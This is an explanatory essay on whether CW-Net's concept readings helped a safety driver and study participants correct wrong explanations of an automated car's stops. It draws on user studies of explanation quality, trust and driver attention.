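CW-Net's main design has an advantage over Alpamayo-1.5 because *R′* can't bypass the concepts, whereas Alpamayo-1.5 can plan a path from the car's recent speed and make little use of its own text. But any one of CW-Net's eight outputs could still have little effect on the choice of path. For example, ASV could rise to 99% while *R′* ranked the paths almost entirely by the other seven.

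## Why people blamed the cone, and what changed their minds

The driver had good reason to blame the cone. It had been there every time the car stopped until the team took it away, and it was the most noticeable thing nearby. Cones had also caused trouble for other automated cars. In 2021 a driverless Waymo taxi blocked a road in Arizona where cones closed off a lane, according to BBC News' *Waymo self-driving taxi confused by traffic cones flees help*. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, found in 2022 that roadside objects could make planners stop, and protesters in San Francisco used cones to halt driverless cars in 2023.

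Even in the Waymo case, the cones don't explain everything. Vice reports that construction workers picked up all the cones while the taxi was stuck, but it didn't move until roadside assistance came close. It then drove away and got stuck again about a minute later when more cones appeared. Waymo told the passenger that a remote specialist had given "incorrect guidance", according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Driverless Waymo taxi gets stuck in Chandler traffic, runs from support crew*. The cones probably started the trouble, but a passenger couldn't separate their effect from that of the specialist's mistake.

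### Looking for a purpose

People tend to explain an automated car's behaviour much as they explain a person's, by what it was trying to do. In *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024), Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues had 54 people watch short animated traffic scenes and explain the actions of a blue car. The instructions called it a "self-driving car" for half of them and a "car" for the rest. Another 382 people then rated the explanations.

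People referred to goals, desires and intentions as much when explaining the self-driving car as when explaining the ordinary car. Even when they were asked only to describe what the car did, 38% of their descriptions included phrases that express a purpose, such as "wait to" or "in order to". Raters also tended to give higher scores for quality and trustworthiness to explanations that seemed to mention the car's goals more, and this feature predicted the scores better than any other.

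Someone who thinks this way about an unexpected stop will look for something a sensible driver would stop for. This often works, because a planner that learned from human driving stops for many of the same things. It failed in the cone case because the stop served no purpose, and the cone was the only visible object that could seem like a reason for it.

The study doesn't show that people keep believing such explanations after seeing evidence against them. Its scenes mostly showed sensible driving, such as a car waiting for pedestrians, and the raters judged whether an explanation was satisfying, not whether it was true.

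The raters were slightly less satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the car's behaviour. The removal test produced a statement of this kind, that the car would still have stopped without the cone. This refuted the driver's guess but gave no reason for the stop. The ASV reading gave one, and people may give up an explanation more easily when they have another to replace it.

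Drivers can also feel pressure to have an answer ready. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (2026) describes drivers who followed software's routing, pick-up and drop-off decisions. They had little training in the software's logic, but passengers still asked them to explain its decisions. The drivers pieced together answers from whatever cues and experience they had, partly because passengers might otherwise have distrusted them. Their cars were not self-driving, and the Motional driver was with colleagues rather than passengers. But a safety driver is in a similar position, and has a further reason to settle on an explanation quickly, because the explanation affects when to take over.

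### The parked cars and the cyclist

The driver also guessed wrong in the other two situations that Kenny and colleagues describe.

| What the car did | Driver's explanation | Reading on the display | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped beside a cone | The cone | ASV peaked | The car stopped again without the cone |
| Kept stopping shortly before a pick-up and drop-off zone | The zone | "Close to another vehicle" was high | The car drove on after the driver moved it away from parked cars |
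| Stopped for a cyclist | The planner had responded to the cyclist | "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% | The backup safety systems had made the stop |

A robotaxi is supposed to stop at a pick-up zone, so a car that halts just short of one seems to have arrived a little early. A driver who blamed the zone might have tried another destination, while one who suspected the parked cars could move away from them, and doing so freed the car. The readings in this test came from the parallel version of CW-Net, which does not influence the driving, but they still pointed to a remedy that worked.

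The cyclist case is the most serious of the three because the car stopped when it should have, so the driver had little reason to wonder why. A driver who wrongly believes that the planner responds to cyclists may wait too long before braking, while one who wrongly blames cones will expect some needless stops.

Tomov writes that the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist after noticing the low reading, and that later analysis justified the caution. MIT News adds that a driver with this information could slow down or switch to manual driving sooner in similar situations. To benefit, the driver only needed to doubt that the planner would stop, not to know about the missing input features.

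However, the reading gave less information about this encounter than it seemed to. CW-Net's classifier had detected almost none of the cyclists in the held-out data, so anyone who knew that would have expected a low reading beside any cyclist. The display was useful because it alerted a driver to a general weakness they might not have known about.

The driver might also have discovered the problem from the dashboard map alone. Since the planner had chosen paths that led to a collision, the green line should have run into or very close to the cyclist while the car was braking. But the driver would have had to compare the line with the cyclist's position and realise that something other than the planner was stopping the car, which is harder than interpreting a reading below 1%.

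These cases can't show how often safety drivers misjudge their cars, because Kenny and colleagues chose ones in which they thought the explanations had helped.

### The study of 120 people

To test the explanations on more people, Kenny and colleagues ran an online study with 120 participants in two groups. They watched videos of the events and rated, on a 7-point scale, how much they agreed with the driver's wrong explanation. One group received CW-Net's explanations. The researchers told the control group only that the car had learned from human experts.

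Average agreement was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them. The researchers express the difference as Cohen's *d*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual scores, *s*:

$$d = \frac{5.46 - 3.37}{s} = 1.58$$

This makes *s* about 1.3 points. For the cone alone, *d* was 1.04, above the 0.8 conventionally considered large.

If scores in both groups followed a bell curve with this spread, more than 85% of the control group would have scored above 4, the middle of the scale, compared with about a third of the group that saw CW-Net's explanations. So the explanations had a big effect, but a sizeable minority of those who saw them probably still leaned towards the driver's view. The whole group's average of 3.37 is closer to mild doubt than to firm rejection.

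On the same assumption, the cone result means that a random member of the control group would agree with the driver more than a random member of the other group about 77% of the time. The explanation may have been just as convincing for the cone as it was overall, even though the effect was smaller. If each person's overall score was an average of three ratings, some of the random variation would have cancelled out. Three situations with a *d* of 1.04 each would give an overall *d* of 1.58 if people's ratings in the three were weakly correlated, at about 0.15.

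The control group makes the result harder to interpret. Its participants were told that the car learned from human experts, which may have encouraged them to assume that it stopped for a sensible reason, and so to blame the cone. The other group saw an explanation that openly conflicted with the driver's, and some participants may have guessed that the researchers thought the driver was wrong.

A stricter comparison would also have shown concept readings to the control group, but from an unrelated moment. If agreement with the driver had fallen just as far, people would have been responding to being given an alternative explanation, whether or not it was accurate. One hint of this is that participants also moved towards the ASV explanation for a stop that the trajectory generator had caused.

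### Doubting the cone and predicting the car

The ratings measure whether people accept a wrong explanation, and someone can reject it without knowing what the car will do next. Suppose three participants all give the cone explanation a 2, and someone then removes the cone. The first participant thinks something about the place makes the planner respond as if a vehicle were there, so they expect the car to stop again. The second thinks a real vehicle is parked just outside the picture and expects another stop only while it remains there. The third has no idea why the car stopped and can only guess.

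A wrong explanation can also produce correct predictions for a while. The driver who blamed the cone would have correctly expected the car to stop on every run until the team took the cone away.

The study compared two groups and did not track whether individual people changed their minds. The group that had CW-Net's explanations agreed less with the driver. We can reasonably infer that the explanations would lead many people to drop the belief, but a driver who has already been through several stops beside a cone may be harder to persuade than someone who has just watched a video.

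How much people like an explanation is also a poor guide to whether it helps them predict what a system will do. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions of simple programs, such as one that decided whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. But in their own traffic scenes, raters preferred explanations that mentioned goals. A designer who chose the car explanations people liked most might therefore pick a different kind from a designer who tested which ones improved predictions.

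### The studies in the published paper

The published paper does test prediction. The Rundown reports that the explanations improved people's predictions, including predictions of surprising events in a study of situational awareness. That study compared the explanations with information about speed and steering, and included 99 people who had passed attention checks. MIT News calls the improvement significant.

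*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) quotes a standard definition of situational awareness as perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means and anticipating what will happen next. The driver beside the cone perceived the scene correctly but misunderstood how the cone and the stop were related, so they would have anticipated the wrong thing on the next run. CW-Net's concepts are meant to help with understanding.

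The comparison with speed and steering is fairer than the one in the 2024 study, because both kinds of display give people some information about the car. But speed and steering are still a fairly easy baseline to beat, because they describe what the car is already doing and give little sign of an upcoming stop until it begins to slow. A map of the detected objects and the planned path would be a harder baseline, and Motional's test car already had these on its dashboard.

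The result is also harder to interpret because a person was driving in the study's public-road recordings. If the correct answer was what the recorded car did next, participants were predicting a human driver. If it was the path the planner would have chosen, they were predicting the software, but in situations a human driver had created. A planner that is in control can end up in odd positions, such as standing still beside a cone, and a safety driver most needs to predict what it will do in those situations.

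The paper's other online study included only nine experts from Motional, along with 30 non-experts. If each person contributed one score, the 95% margin of error on the average would be about three quarters of the spread between individuals for the experts and a little over a third for the non-experts, so only a large effect would show clearly among the experts. The Rundown points out that researchers have not yet shown whether CW-Net reduces crashes, or whether its explanations arrive early enough for a driver to intervene reliably.

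### When the explanation looks wrong

A driver who sees "Approaching stopped vehicle" at a high percentage on an empty road may conclude that the car is bad at driving. *What Did My Car Say?* (Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues, 2024) found that wrong explanations have this effect even when the driving is faultless. In the study, 232 people watched videos of a simulated automated car that explained its actions on the dashboard and in a computer voice. Each person saw nine driving situations three times, with only the explanation changed. In one version, the car correctly announced that it was braking for a pedestrian. In another, it gave a wrong reason, such as a cyclist. In the third, it also misstated its own action, such as announcing a merge while slowing down.

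| Average rating, from 0 to 10 | Correct explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort with relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |

A wrong reason alone lowered confidence in the driving by about a point and a half. When the car misstated its action, confidence fell further if the announced action would have caused an accident. Participants probably spotted the errors more easily because they saw the same scene three times. Many of them were students, with an average age of under 24.

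To the driver, an ASV peak on an empty road looks just like the wrong reasons that Kaufman and colleagues describe. The driver is right to lose confidence in the original planner if the confusion was in that planner, but not if it arose in CW-Net's classifier.

ASV's false-alarm rate is about 50%, so this would be a regular problem if the preprint's version ran on ordinary roads. A driver who saw that many apparently false readings might distrust the car, or might stop looking at the display and miss an important one.

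People can also believe wrong explanations too readily. Kaufman and colleagues cite an earlier study by Cabitza and others, in which non-experts tended not to notice errors in a system's explanations and assumed the system was right. Whether people notice an error may depend on what they can check. Anyone watching Kaufman and colleagues' videos could see that the "cyclist" was a pedestrian. A driver with CW-Net can likewise see that there is no stopped vehicle, but can't see whether the ASV output made the car stop. A driver who sees that the road is empty may therefore accept the causal part of the explanation without checking it.

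### The driver's attention

CW-Net's developers acknowledge that reading the probabilities takes time. At 50 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 28 metres during a two-second look at a screen. In the test car, the researcher and the support engineer could watch the readings while the safety driver watched the road, but a driver alone would have to do both.

The time pressure also differed. Beside the cone, ASV peaked only shortly before the car stopped, so it gave little warning, but the people in the car could use it once the car was standing still. With the cyclist, the driver could apply what the display had shown to the next approach. In both cases, the benefit came mostly from learning about the planner between events, which doesn't require anyone to read percentages during an emergency.

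Wang and colleagues' experiment shows how extra information can hinder drivers. They put 48 drivers in a simulator with a partly automated car that failed without warning six times, for instance by not responding to a pedestrian who stepped into the road. One group had no added display. Another saw boxes around the objects the car had detected, so a missing box around a hazard suggested that the car hadn't detected it. A third group saw the car's planned path as a green line, and the fourth saw both.

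Drivers who saw only the boxes rated their situational awareness 0.61 points higher than those without a display, and 0.45 points higher than those who saw both the boxes and the path. The overall average was 5.2. Adding the path therefore removed about three quarters of the benefit. Wang and colleagues had expected the combination to help drivers see when the planned path ran into an undetected hazard, but they suggest it may have overloaded them. Motional's display also combined detected objects with a planned path, and it added CW-Net's percentages.

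The displays with a planned path also raised drivers' trust in the car, by 16 points without the boxes and 21 with them, on a scale where the average was 46. The drivers gave these ratings after events in which the car had just failed, so more trust was hardly the right response. This is a reason not to judge an explanation display by how much people trust the car.

The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. Drivers who reported greater awareness took over successfully more often, so Wang and colleagues argue that a display helps mainly by improving awareness. But the study had only twelve drivers per display, so it could easily have missed moderate effects, and the drivers rated their own awareness.

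*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) reported a similar drawback among people who supervise automated ships. It studied a system that steers ships away from collisions and explains its proposed manoeuvres. Participants generally found the explanations useful, but their answers also suggested a higher workload. The explanations were contrastive, showing only what distinguishes the proposed manoeuvre from the original route or another option. One participant thought they could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved.

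A contrastive version of CW-Net's display could compare the chosen path with the best path that keeps moving, and show only the concept that contributed most to the stop's higher reward. When the car stopped beside the cone, the driver would have had one item to read instead of a column of percentages. That item would have been ASV only if ASV had made the planner choose to stop, so the display would also have given better evidence about the cause. The planner would have to recalculate the rewards with each concept changed in turn, which takes little extra computation for a network with eight inputs.
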